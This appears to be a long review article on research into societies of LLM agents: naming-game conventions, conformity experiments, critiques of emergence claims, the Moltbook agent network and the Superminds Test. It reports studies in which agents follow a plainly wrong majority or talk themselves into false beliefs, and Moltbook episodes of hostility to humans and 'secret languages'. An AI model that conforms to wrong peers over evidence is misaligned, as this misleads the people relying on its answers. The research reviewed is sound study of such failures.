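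Each of these populations ran on a single model. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) combined different models from the same family, including GPT-5 and Claude 5. In one set of runs, 8 agents used Claude Opus 5, 8 used Sonnet 5 and 8 used Haiku 4.5. Each agent started with a memory full of its model's label, a meaningless five-letter string. The prompt offered no reward for matching other agents.

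In all seven families, the population most often adopted the strongest model's label. When only two models competed, the stronger one won 67 to 83 percent of runs in the four families tested. Three models of about the same size from different families had no clear winner.

Minegishi and colleagues' proposed explanation is that if 60 percent of the labels in an agent's memory are the same, a stronger model outputs that label more than 60 percent of the time. Its agents therefore repeat their own label for longer, and the weaker agents' memories fill up with it. The agents exchange only labels, so persuasion plays no part. In a group that combines one expensive model with many cheap ones, a common way to save money, the expensive model's arbitrary tendencies would probably spread.

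These runs are also among the few with current models, but they include at most 24 agents. Going from 3 agents to 24 multiplied the encounters needed for agreement by 14 to 19, so each agent needed about twice as many turns. That increase is modest, but such a narrow range is weak evidence about how thousands of agents would behave.

### Agreement is not competence

No letter or label was the right answer, so these experiments can't test for collective intelligence or show whether a group is good at finding right answers. De Marzo told Öz that "a basic ingredient is in place" but that the results don't show agents working together on complex tasks.

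When one option is better, a strong majority force can be a handicap. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave groups of 50 agents pairs of real opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. The models have preferences on these topics, so the formula needs a second number, the bias *h*:

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

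A bias of 0.3 acts on an agent like an extra lead of 0.3 in the votes. In an evenly split group of agents with this bias and a β of 3, each agent picks the option it favors 86 percent of the time, and the group soon settles on that option. But if 95 percent of the group starts on the other side (*m* = −0.9), each agent picks its favored option less than 3 percent of the time. The group stays where it is, and each member keeps supporting an opinion it would reject in a balanced group.

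Whether a group can get stuck depends on both numbers, since a strong enough bias always determines the outcome. Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents always came to support renewable energy, however few agents supported it at the start. They normally settled on classifying people by gender self-identification rather than biological sex, but could get stuck on the alternative. The share of the 100 opinion pairs in the range where groups can get stuck was more than 60 percent for Gemma, about 60 percent for Gemini and about 30 percent for ChatGPT. The researchers call such a state misaligned, meaning that it differs from where the group would have gone from an even start, whether or not it is harmful or false.

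Temporary pressure can have the same effect as a bad start. When the researchers added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 and later removed them, the group kept the opinion the stubborn agents had imposed, even though none of its members remembered them. The researchers describe the number needed as small, but the stubborn agents made up 41 percent of the combined group of 85. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion only while they were present.

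Models can also follow a majority that is plainly wrong. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes a follow-up modeled on Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people had to say which of several lines matched another in length. The models were always right when they answered alone, but they began to choose the wrong line when told that a group had chosen it. They did so more often if the group consisted of "scientists" or "judges" than of "kids" or "chatbots". *Network Topology Does Not Matter* found that, with four of eight models, populations talked themselves into false beliefs without such prompting.

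Communication does not reliably help agents agree. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) had agents choose between red and blue when their preferences were evenly divided. With most of the open models, the largest group of one color was smaller when neighbors could communicate than when they couldn't, and often no larger than if the agents had acted at random.

A group's ability to catch its own mistakes depends heavily on how agents respond when a few peers dissent from a wrong majority. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) showed agents the answers of seven peers and varied how many were right. Among models with at least 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 7.1 percent of answers followed the wrong majority when no peer dissented with the right answer, 6.0 percent when one did and 1.3 percent when three did. Among models with 7 to 14 billion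 parameters, the rate was 10.4 percent with no dissenter and 13.5 percent with one, and it fell substantially only as the dissenters approached a majority. One agent that notices an error may therefore help its neighbors somewhat if they run on a large model, but if they run on a smaller one, several other agents need to notice the error too.

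## 2025: are the patterns emergent or supplied?

In the naming game, the designers seemed to supply only a list of letters and a reward for matching. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that they had also supplied a model that had probably read about such games in its training text. Designers rarely mean to put a result into a simulation, but there are several ways to do it by accident:

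- The prompt names the behavior. In one simulation of fake news, the instructions told agents that people often exhibit confirmation bias and that they should "demonstrate a similar tendency".
- A role implies the behavior. Project Sid's priests had descriptions that made preaching almost certain.
- The model recognizes a textbook experiment and gives the textbook result.
- A similar model scores the outcome. Both models may have the same mistaken idea of how people behave, so their agreement proves little.
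- The researchers report one run as typical. With only eight agents, any single run of the "Dog" or "Cat" experiment would have looked like a preference.

### Does the model know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg showed the naming game's prompt to 14 models, ten times each. They asked what theory it resembled, what a player should do after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer predicted that everyone would converge, though many did. Barrie and Törnberg argue that agents working out a convention and agents reproducing a known result would leave the same record. They don't claim to have shown that the naming game's agents were reciting what they had read.

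They also objected to a rule in the program. After a match, the rule cuts an agent's list of names to the one that matched, which makes another match more likely.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the experiment, answered both objections in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They asked the models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and the models always answered one player. This matters because the best strategy against one partner can stop a group from agreeing. Suppose agents 1 and 2 match on M, while agents 3 and 4 match on Q. If all four stick with their first success, as the models recommend, the group never settles on one name, because some agents would have to give up a name that has worked for them. Cutting down the list can create the same obstacle.

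Prior knowledge also can't easily explain which name wins, since textbooks give no reason to prefer M over Q. It doesn't explain why populations running on Llama 3.1 70B sometimes abandoned an agreed name even without stubborn agents promoting another. The agents may well have learned from training to repeat a successful choice, which helps a convention form. The collective bias and the tipping points are better evidence of effects that arose from interaction between the agents.

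Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that published research in the training data is more likely to influence results in other games. In their informal tests in early 2024, most models cited published research as the basis for their choices in the ultimatum game. This weakens Light Society's finding that its agents made offers within the human range, since a model trained on research reporting that range can reproduce it.

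### How researchers check their simulations

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies in which interacting agents were supposed to reproduce human social behavior. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking people whether a conversation seemed believable, and 22 used such checks as their main method. In some studies, a language model was the judge. About half the studies included an objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg consider progress over older agent-based models. One person classified all the studies, so a second reader might have classified some differently.

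An objective comparison can still test the wrong thing. If researchers want to know how a social network's ranking formula affects its users, showing that the agents' posts read like human posts doesn't help much. The researchers would need to compare what agents and people share, or whom they follow, when the ranking changes.

Most of the 35 studies also relied on a single run. In Larooij and Törnberg's example, 100 agents each have 10 interactions per step for 100 steps, so a run takes 100,000 model calls. At mid-2025 prices, this cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with GPT-4.1. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten repeats of every combination, takes 1,000 runs and would cost $5,000 or $100,000. (They put the second figure at half a million dollars, but their prices give $100,000.) That is beyond many university budgets. Ten repeats of one setting, however,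 would have cost $50 to $1,000, so expense hardly justifies running a small simulation only once.

### Six principles

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) turns complaints like these into six requirements for simulations used to make claims about people. The initials of the requirements spell PIMMUR. The first version applied them to 39 papers, and a September 2026 revision covers 576 studies from 350 papers.

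| Principle | Requirement | Studies that comply |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to invented statistics | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents retain information between rounds | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Instructions don't push agents toward the result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Models can't work out what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
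| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on people, not only with a theory | 36.1% |

The percentages leave out studies that didn't report enough detail to judge. At least 91.1 percent of studies broke one principle or more, and only 14 studies met all six.

The team tested for unawareness by giving the original instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, and asking what the experiment was about. The models were right 65.2 percent of the time, compared with 50.8 percent for older models in the first version. The team concludes that more capable models make worse subjects. That is plausible, but the two audits covered different sets of papers, which could account for part of the rise. A model that can identify an experiment when asked also may not act on that knowledge.

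The same six models judged whether the instructions steered agents toward the result, and on average they flagged 50.6 percent of prompts. This figure is much less reliable, because the models disagreed widely: Gemini 3.7 found no steering in 73 percent of the studies, and GPT-5.6 found none in only 28 percent. The models' agreement with human reviewers was also only moderate. They tended to treat personality descriptions as steering, while the reviewers accepted them as a normal part of simulating varied people.

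Ten of the studies simulated open-ended societies, the type closest to Smallville and Project Sid. Among these, 87.5 percent of the studies with enough detail met the unawareness requirement, but none met the realism requirement.

### Five experiments under stricter conditions

The team also reran five published experiments. It chose experiments that had violated the principle on control or the one on awareness, so the five don't represent the field.

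| Experiment | Change in the rerun | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news | No instruction to show confirmation bias | Share of agents believing the story fell from 56% to 33% |
| Social balance | Agents inferred who was friends with whom from conversation | Balanced trios fell from 61% to 34% |
| Telephone game | No instruction to be "as accurate as possible" | The message lost its meaning faster |
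| Herd effect | Agents heard their peers' views in a discussion instead of reading a tally | Agents changed their answers less often |
| Network growth | Agents chose friends after talking, without seeing friend counts | A few agents still collected far more friends than the rest |

The fake news rerun is the easiest to interpret because the team removed only one instruction. The gap between the versions with and without it remained when the team reworded the prompts.

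In the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory of social balance, a group of three is balanced if all three are friends or if two friends share an enemy. A later version also counts three mutual enemies as balanced. In the original experiment, agents read a list of who liked whom, and some cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. In the rerun, an agent whose two friends were enemies of each other typically remarked on the tension and stayed friends with both.

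In an ablation, making the agents talk hardly changed the share of balanced trios. The share fell by 14 percentage points when the agents also had varied profiles, and by 26 points when the setup no longer revealed the theory. But neither version has a chance level for comparison. If a coin flip decided whether each pair were friends or enemies, 62.5 percent of trios would be balanced, so the original 61 percent may not have shown any tendency toward balance, even apart from the faults the team found in the prompt.

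The herd effect is harder to judge. A tally shows exactly how many peers chose an answer, whereas an agent in a discussion has to work this out. People, too, might conform less to a majority they can't see clearly, so the weaker effect doesn't prove that the original one was an artifact. The criticism that the peers were fictitious doesn't apply to De Marzo and colleagues' experiments with two letters, where the list recorded other agents' actual choices.

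The network experiment broke three principles, but its main result held up, at least with 300 agents instead of the original 2,500. A broken principle is therefore a reason to check a result, and the 91.1 percent does not estimate how many findings are false.

### Is the group more than its members?

Removing a leading instruction can show that a pattern doesn't depend on it, but the agents might still be acting individually rather than as a group. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) introduces a test to distinguish the two, based on how well agents' behavior predicts what happens next.

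Suppose two agents each choose "low" or "high" at random, and succeed only if they choose differently:

| Agent A | Agent B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Failure |
| Low | High | Success |
| High | Low | Success |
| High | High | Failure |

An observer who sees only A's choice, or only B's, still has to guess the outcome, since success and failure are equally likely. An observer who sees both choices knows the outcome. In information theory, each choice alone carries 0 bits of information about the outcome, and the two together carry 1 bit, which is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Information that exists only in the combination is called synergy.

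If the agents always made the same choice and that choice decided the outcome, either one would supply the whole bit, and their information would be redundant. Information can also be unique to one agent. For two agents and an outcome *Y*, the total is:

*I*(*A*, *B*; *Y*) = *redundant* + *unique to A* + *unique to B* + *synergy*

The number of terms explodes as agents are added, so Riedl used simpler scores for larger groups. The main one is:

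*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

Here *V*ₜ is the group's error in round *t* and *X*ₖ,ₜ is agent *k*'s guess. The score is positive if the group's error gives more information about its next error than the total from each agent's guess taken separately. Ten agents that all supply the same bit would score 1 − 10 = −9. Redundancy can hide synergy, so a negative score doesn't rule it out.

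Riedl applied the test to a game in which ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many others there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 203 and everyone says 20. The total of 200 is too low, so everyone moves up to 21. Now the total is 210, which is too high, and everyone moves back. To reach 203, three agents have to move up to 21 while seven stay at 20.

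GPT-4.1 agents played this game in 200 groups for each of three prompts. The first prompt contained only the rules, the second added a persona for each agent with an occupation, personality and values, and the third also added the instruction to "think about what other agents might do". For comparison, Riedl scrambled the records by swapping the agents' identities or shifting their guesses in time.

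Across the groups, synergy was above chance with all three prompts. But the guesses of three agents, taken together, reliably predicted the group's next error only when the prompt told agents to think about others. Groups given this prompt also showed the clearest lasting differences between agents. Under the other two prompts, any synergy was poorly aligned with the target.

However, the instruction didn't significantly raise the success rate. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but groups did better when both were high, meaning that agents made different contributions toward a shared aim. In preliminary runs with 3 to 15 agents, each additional agent reduced the odds of success by about 8 percent. Riedl didn't compare the groups with a single agent, so the experiment isn't a test of collective intelligence.

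Only about 3.5 percent of individual groups passed the main test at the usual 5 percent threshold, no more than chance would produce. The evidence comes from combining hundreds of groups, so the method can compare prompts over many runs, but it couldn't establish whether a single society, such as Project Sid's 500 agents, was coordinating.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) goes further, proposing that behavior should count as emergent only if it carries synergy about the outcome. This would exclude some good examples. Once a population has settled on a name, any one agent's choice reveals everyone else's, so the information is redundant, even though no designer chose the name. The test also doesn't show who supplied a pattern. If a designer told three agents to guess high and seven to guess low, their guesses might still complement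 one another. Riedl prompted agents to consider the others but didn't specify who should guess high, so the agents divided the roles themselves, though their attention to others came from the designer.

### Simulating people or studying agents

Researchers can address the worry about training data by using agents to predict a human result that the model can't have been trained on. In *Evolving Collective Cognition in Human–Agent Hybrid Societies*, Zhang, Huang and Wang (2025) re-created a South Korean study of greenery and community life that was published after their agents' model was released. They placed ten agents in each setting and gave them a questionnaire.

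| Measure | Agents, little → much greenery | People, little → much greenery |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | 4.6 → 3.6 | 4.0 → 1.6 |
| Exploitation | 4.3 → 3.4 | 5.0 → 1.4 |
| Indifference | 3.7 → 2.7 | 5.1 → 1.3 |

The human figures use one of the study's two measures of greenery. The agents' scores all moved in the same direction as the human scores, but the human differences were several times as large, and the agents' fall in indifference wasn't statistically significant. The model can't have memorized this study, but the idea that parks are good for communities is much older and could have been enough to produce the right direction. Predicting a result that surprised the researchers would be more convincing.

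In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 30 agents discussed plans for a waste incinerator. Each was assigned to favor the environment, favor economic development or be neutral. When a researcher posing as a new resident made a reasoned case for the environment, 90 percent of the neutral agents adopted that position. Reasoned arguments for development mostly failed. An assigned role evidently doesn't determine what an agent will do, which supports the defenders. But Zhang and colleagues attribute the tilt toward the environment to cultural biases in the training data, so the pattern may have come from the model rather than from the agents' discussion.

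Ablations can support the case that a pattern is emergent without using human data. In Project Sid, for example, runs with a frozen constitution showed that rewriting the law affected the agents' behavior, regardless of what the model had learned about taxes in training. Such evidence supports claims about how the agents work, but not claims that people would do the same.

For some purposes, the claim about agents is the one that matters. *The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies of how a group of machines behaves, because such a group doesn't have to resemble a human one. Suppose an AI developer wants to know whether 1,000 copies of a model will agree on a file format. The model's biases and knowledge of coordination games don't invalidate this experiment, because the copies will have both in the real job. But the result would still be spoiled if the prompt was leading and the agents will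 work under a different one, or if the model recognized the experiment and behaved differently during it.

### Checks for a claim of emergence

The failures above suggest what researchers should do before they credit a pattern to the agents:

- Publish every prompt, role and starting goal, then rerun the simulation without any instruction that names the pattern. One such instruction accounted for 23 percentage points of belief in the fake news. On an open network such as Moltbook, the prompts that human owners give their agents matter too.
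- Ask the model what the experiment is about. If it knows, disguise the experiment and run it again, as the team did with social balance.
- Work out what random choices would produce. Coin flips would have balanced as many trios as the original agents did.
- Change one thing at a time. The herd rerun replaced a clear signal with a vague one, so it couldn't settle why agents conformed less.
- Measure what agents do, and check any model that acts as a judge against people. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 read the same prompts and disagreed about nearly half of the field.
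- Repeat the run, and then repeat it with another model. Most of the studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed skipped even the first step.
- If the claim is that agents coordinate, compare them with scrambled records of the same agents and with a single agent working alone. Riedl made the first comparison, but without the second nobody can tell whether the group was worth having.
- If the claim is about people, compare the size of an effect as well as its direction. Greenery reduced distrust among both agents and people, but by less than half as much among the agents.

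## Early 2026: Moltbook, a social network of AI agents

Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook on January 28, 2026. As on Reddit, users post in topic-based communities, here called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down. People can read the site, but the rules allow only agents to write. Thousands of people wrote the agents' prompts, and nobody has a complete list of them, unlike in the simulations described so far, where one team wrote the prompts and could publish them.

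The agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. Each owner picks the model and describes the agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md. A second file, SKILL.md, comes from Moltbook and explains how to use the site. The agent then repeats a cycle known as the heartbeat:

1. A timer wakes the agent. Moltbook's file sets a minimum of four hours between visits.
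2. The program fetches posts from the site.
3. The model decides whether to post, comment or do neither, based on the two files and what it has just read.
4. The agent stays dormant until the timer wakes it again.

Owners can also tell an agent to post at any time, and a mention by another agent can trigger an immediate reply. SKILL.md suggests topics, such as "share something you helped your human with today".

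### Two million accounts

According to Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), more than 150,000 agents registered in the site's first 72 hours, and by January 31 they were publishing nearly 43,000 posts a day. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity." Then the security firm Wiz found a flaw that let anyone open Moltbook's database and post as any agent. The 1.5 million agents registered by then belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, and nothing stopped an owner from registering more with a simple script. The site went offline to fix the flaw and reset every agent's login key.

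In March, Meta announced that it was buying the site, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs, and the companies did not disclose the price. The site is still running, and in June it listed about 2.9 million registered agents, about 207,000 of them with a verified human owner.

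Far fewer agents have written anything than have registered. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments up to October 6. These came from 184,909 agents, about 6 percent of the number registered in June. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and has since fallen to less than a tenth of that. Agents still publish about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new ones start participating each day.

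Moltbook's statistics resemble those of human networks in several ways. A few posts get most of the comments, and interest in a post fades with age much as it does on Twitter. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10 percent of posts received 96.64 percent of all upvotes. This is weak evidence that the agents behave like people, because a feed that ranks posts by votes shows popular posts to more readers. It would concentrate attention on a few posts whether the readers were people or agents. De Marzo and colleagues also found a difference from Reddit, where a post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook it has only about six times as many.

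### Who was posting?

The site became famous for agents that discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion and declared humanity obsolete. Ning Li tried to find out how much of this came from the agents by looking at when they posted. An agent that follows its timer should post at regular intervals, whereas an owner who steps in makes the intervals uneven. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

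*CoV* = *standard deviation of the gaps between posts* / *average gap*

Suppose an agent's posts are 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours apart. The average gap is 4 hours and the coefficient of variation is about 0.2. If the gaps are 0.5, 0.5, 14 and 1 hours, the average is still 4 hours, but the coefficient is above 1.4.

Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts in the first two weeks, 15.3 percent were autonomous, 54.8 percent were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. The other 82 percent of agents had too few posts to classify.

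These percentages are uncertain because an agent can have a high coefficient without any human involvement. Li says an agent decides on each visit whether to post. If it has the same probability *p* of posting every time, its coefficient is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on half of its visits would score 0.71, and only agents that post on more than three-quarters of their visits would count as autonomous. The shutdown could also distort the scores. Li says the site was offline for 44 hours. An agent with one gap of that length and ten gaps of 4 hours has a coefficient of about 1.5, so unless the long gap is left out, it would count as human-influenced even though its posting was otherwise perfectly regular.

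The method could also make the opposite error and class a spam script as an autonomous agent, since a script posts at least as regularly as an agent that reads its feed. The agents classed as autonomous published a median of 11.3 posts a day, but a four-hour timer allows only six visits, so many of them must have been running on some other schedule. The results also depend heavily on the choice of method. An earlier version of *The Moltbook Illusion*, dated five days before the revision, covered fewer days and included agents with as few as three posts. It classed 26.5 percent of agents as autonomous and 36.8 percent as human-influenced.

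Li's main check uses the restart on February 3. Because Moltbook had reset the login keys, owners had to reconnect their agents, and Li expected agents with closely involved owners to return first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. But the 36.9 percent figure comes from the earlier classification, while the revised one gives 54.8 percent, and elsewhere Li writes that the autonomous agents came back first. In the revision, timing is also no longer associated with promotional content or the type of owner account.

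### The famous episodes

Ning Li traced each of six well-known themes to the first post that contained matching keywords. The last column shows how many times smaller each theme's share of posts was after the restart.

| Theme | Timing of the first poster | Li's verdict | Fall after the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | Human-driven | 2.5 times |
| Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion | Irregular | Human-driven | 2.9 times |
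| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | Human-driven | 2.5 times |
| Hostility to humans | In between | Human-driven | 7.2 times |
| Talk of "my human" | Unknown | Suggested by the site | 3.9 times |
| Secret languages | Unknown | Mixed | 1.6 times |

None of the themes began with a clearly autonomous agent, but this is not decisive because only four of the first posters could be classified. Four agents picked at random would have about an even chance of including none from the autonomous 15.3 percent.

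The fall after the restart is better evidence, especially for hostility to humans, which dropped from 0.43 to 0.06 percent of posts. Li reasons that people had been keeping these posts going. But every theme shrank, including "my human", which had been in the site's instructions. The overall mix of posts was changing, with promotional posts growing from 20 to 28 percent. The keywords are also crude. In the earlier version, they include the phrase "humans are", so a post saying humans are kind would count as hostile.

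Li also takes the deliberate absurdity of the religion's founding post ("The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain.") as a sign of a human author. But any chatbot could write this way on request, or if its SOUL.md were whimsical enough.

The most direct evidence of human involvement comes from Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or found that the posts in them did not exist. Together with the open database and the owners' ability to order any post they wanted, this makes it likely that people were behind most of the famous episodes, though it doesn't prove that a person wrote any particular post. The episodes can't serve as examples of emergence because nobody can list what the owners supplied, whereas the Project Sid researchers knew which 20 agents they had made priests.

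Even the volume of activity was partly staged. Four accounts wrote 32 percent of the comments that Li collected up to February 5, nearly all of them on February 5 itself. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts.

### Did the agents influence one another?

An agent whose owner interferes may still learn from other agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) looked for such learning in the site's first weeks. It defines socialization as a change in an agent's behavior that comes from sustained interaction with the society, beyond the drift that would have happened anyway. To measure it, Li, Li and Zhou compared the meanings of posts by turning them into lists of numbers, as Smallville's program did with memories.

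They began with the society as a whole. After the first few days, the average post had almost the same meaning from one day to any other, while individual posts remained very different from one another. New phrases kept appearing and old ones disappearing. After about three days, posts also stopped becoming more similar to their ten nearest neighbors in meaning, so the site was not turning into an echo chamber. The stable average shows little by itself, because an average over tens of thousands of posts would be stable even if no agent ever read another's work.

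The tests of individual agents are more informative:

- **Drift.** For each agent with at least ten posts, the researchers compared the first half of its posts with the second half. The change was usually small. Agents moved in unrelated directions, and were as likely to move away from the society's average as toward it.
- **Votes.** They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the best scores and the three with the worst, and checked whether its next ten posts were closer to the successful ones. The result looked the same as when they shuffled the scores at random.
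- **Contact.** When an agent commented on a post, they compared the 20 posts it had written before with the 20 it wrote afterward. The later ones were no closer in meaning to the post it had commented on than chance would predict.

The most active agents drifted least. Li, Li and Zhou attribute the general inertia to the underlying model or the agent's initial prompt. This fits how OpenClaw works, since the same SOUL.md shapes the agent on every visit. Averaging also explains part of the active agents' stability, because the average of 200 posts fluctuates less than the average of ten.

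The researchers also looked for leaders. For each day, they drew a network of who had commented on whom and scored the agents with PageRank, which gives more weight to attention from highly scored agents. The top agents' share of influence fell sharply after the first few days. There were never more than a handful of standout agents, and they kept changing. Although a few posts may take almost all the upvotes, they don't keep coming from the same few authors. When the researchers posted questions asking which users were influential, the agents that replied didn't agree on anyone and often referred to things that did not exist.

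Other studies disagree about rewards. *MoltNet* (2026) found conformity and a response to social rewards, and *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites evidence that agents drift from their assigned roles and shift their content toward patterns that attract upvotes. These findings could be compatible with those of Li, Li and Zhou, who tested whether agents learn from the votes on their own posts and from the posts they comment on. Neither test would detect an agent that picks up a style from popular posts in its feed without commenting on them. Averaging over thousands of unresponsive agents could also hide a few strongly responsive ones. And an owner who wants upvotes can rewrite the agent's instructions, which would look like learning by the agent.

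One of the few comparable societies is Chirper.ai, an earlier social network only for agents, which had about 65,000 agents and also ran for months. But Li, Li and Zhou note that its agents used preset models and lacked individual memories, so what they read had less opportunity to change them. Moltbook's agents could have stored what happened to them on the site, so the lack of any measurable effect is more surprising on Moltbook.

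### The Superminds Test

These studies observed what agents happened to post. The Superminds Test, published in April 2026, instead gave the society problems with known answers. Li and colleagues, a team that includes all three researchers who wrote the socialization study, added their own agents to Moltbook, disguised as ordinary ones. These agents posted the problems and then took no part in the discussion.

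The hardest level used 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. The second level used school arithmetic with the facts spread across several comments. A post might ask how many points a basketball player scored in four years, while one comment says she plays 40 games a year and another says she averages 21 points a game. An agent that reads all three can calculate the answer, 3,360. The third level only required counting. A post gave a number and a rule, such as adding two each time, and the next agent had to continue the sequence.

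| Problem | Posts | Posts without a reply | What the replies achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | 3 of 35 threads reached the right answer |
| Scattered arithmetic | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 12 attempts were right |
| Counting | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 replies continued correctly |

The society's score on the expert questions was therefore 0.14 percent. When asked the same questions directly, GPT-5.2 scored 7.0 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 15.7 percent. Li and colleagues chose these two models because they were the most capable in common use among OpenClaw agents. A group shows collective intelligence only if it outperforms its best member, and the society scored far below both models.

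Li and colleagues then looked at only the 35 questions that had drawn comments. At least one comment gave the right answer for four of them, but a language model that judged each thread as a whole found that only three had settled on it. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered five correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered seven. Discussion did not improve on the best comments, but the single models beat the threads by only two to four questions, which could be due to chance. When GPT-5.2 was run again on the same 35 questions, as a baseline for another experiment, it got three right, the same number as the threads.

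The other experiment tested whether the discussions contained useful hints. The researchers removed comments that gave an answer and showed the rest to nine models along with the question. Three models improved, one stayed the same and five got worse, by at most four questions in either direction. One comment helped GPT-5.1, which first chose "ellipsoid" for the shape of a transformed sphere, then corrected itself after reading that the transformation distorts shapes. Of 111 comments, only 3.6 percent contained correct reasoning, and 76.5 percent were superficial or irrelevant. Agents mostly praised the question or said it was interesting.

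Engagement was low across the site, not just on the test posts. The typical thread was about one reply deep. Posts with more upvotes attracted more agents, up to about ten on average, but few longer exchanges. De Marzo and colleagues found a median depth of three among discussions with at least 25 comments, and bigger discussions got wider rather than deeper. Ning Li found that when one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1 percent of the time, compared with 20 to 30 percent in human networks.

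### Unable, or not paying attention?

Li and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not produce collective intelligence, and that the main obstacle is a lack of interaction. The second conclusion is well supported. The society's score on the expert questions is the product of two numbers:

*share of questions solved* = *share that drew comments* × *share of those solved*

or 1.6 percent × 8.6 percent = 0.14 percent. The first number does most of the damage. If every question had drawn a thread as good as those 35, the society would have solved 8.6 percent, slightly more than GPT-5.2 did alone. This is probably too generous, because the questions that drew comments seem to have been easier: GPT-5.2 got 14.3 percent of them right and only 7.0 percent of the full set. But a society that ignores 98 percent of the questions has hardly taken the exam.

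Moltbook's agents had ordinary reasons not to answer the exam questions. The ranking formula may have kept some posts out of agents' feeds, and a count of comments can't distinguish those from posts that agents read and skipped. The comparison is also uneven because the single models were instructed to answer, while nothing in an agent's files told it to spend its visit on an exam question, and its owner paid for the effort. Most people on a general discussion forum would scroll past such a question too.

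Moltbook also had far fewer active agents than the quoted "over two million agents." The number that posted or commented in a single week peaked at about 124,000, during the launch. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what millions of active agents would do. It also didn't vary the population size, which would be necessary to support a claim about scale.

The arithmetic problems are the best evidence that agents can combine information when they try. Agents got 11 of 12 attempts right, and all 12 attempts used facts from other accounts' comments. But the sums were easy, and the agents chose whether to attempt them. In each success, one agent read several comments and did the calculation by itself. No group had to divide a problem, notice a mistake or settle a disagreement, so the result shows only that the agents met a prerequisite for group reasoning.

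However, a lack of replies can't explain the counting results, because agents posted 17 replies there, 10 of which were off-topic or spam. Some of those 10 probably came from accounts that post the same kind of comment everywhere, and a spam script's output isn't evidence of what a language model can do. Either way, a research group with such members would have to get them to write and then filter what they wrote before anyone built on it.

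A fairer test of ability would assign a fixed set of agents to each question, require them to read the whole thread before replying, and give a single agent the same total number of model calls for comparison. This wasn't possible on Moltbook because nobody could assign tasks to its agents. Researchers who gave large groups of agents a hard shared task later in 2026 could run such a test.

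## Spring and summer 2026: small societies run for weeks

While Moltbook was adding agents by the million, researchers built societies of 5 to 18 agents and ran them for longer. One reason for keeping them small was that the computation required can grow much faster than the number of agents. In the simulation by Ji and colleagues, every agent judges every other agent in each round, so 18 agents make 306 judgments and 1,000 agents would make 999,000.

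The other reason was that companies have started to give agents work that lasts weeks, while most tests last minutes or hours. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue that a slight bias, such as a tolerance for risk, can grow over weeks as memories accumulate and other agents respond. Adam Binksmith, who had no part in that project, makes a similar case in Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), saying that people used to ask AI small questions and "now we're handing off whole tasks." His nonprofit, AI Digest, runs AI Village, which by June had been going for 435 days and had 15 agents. Emergence World was meant to be more controlled than AI Village, which Binksmith compares to an ecosystem for an anthropologist to study rather than a controlled experiment.

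### Ten agents and an energy supply

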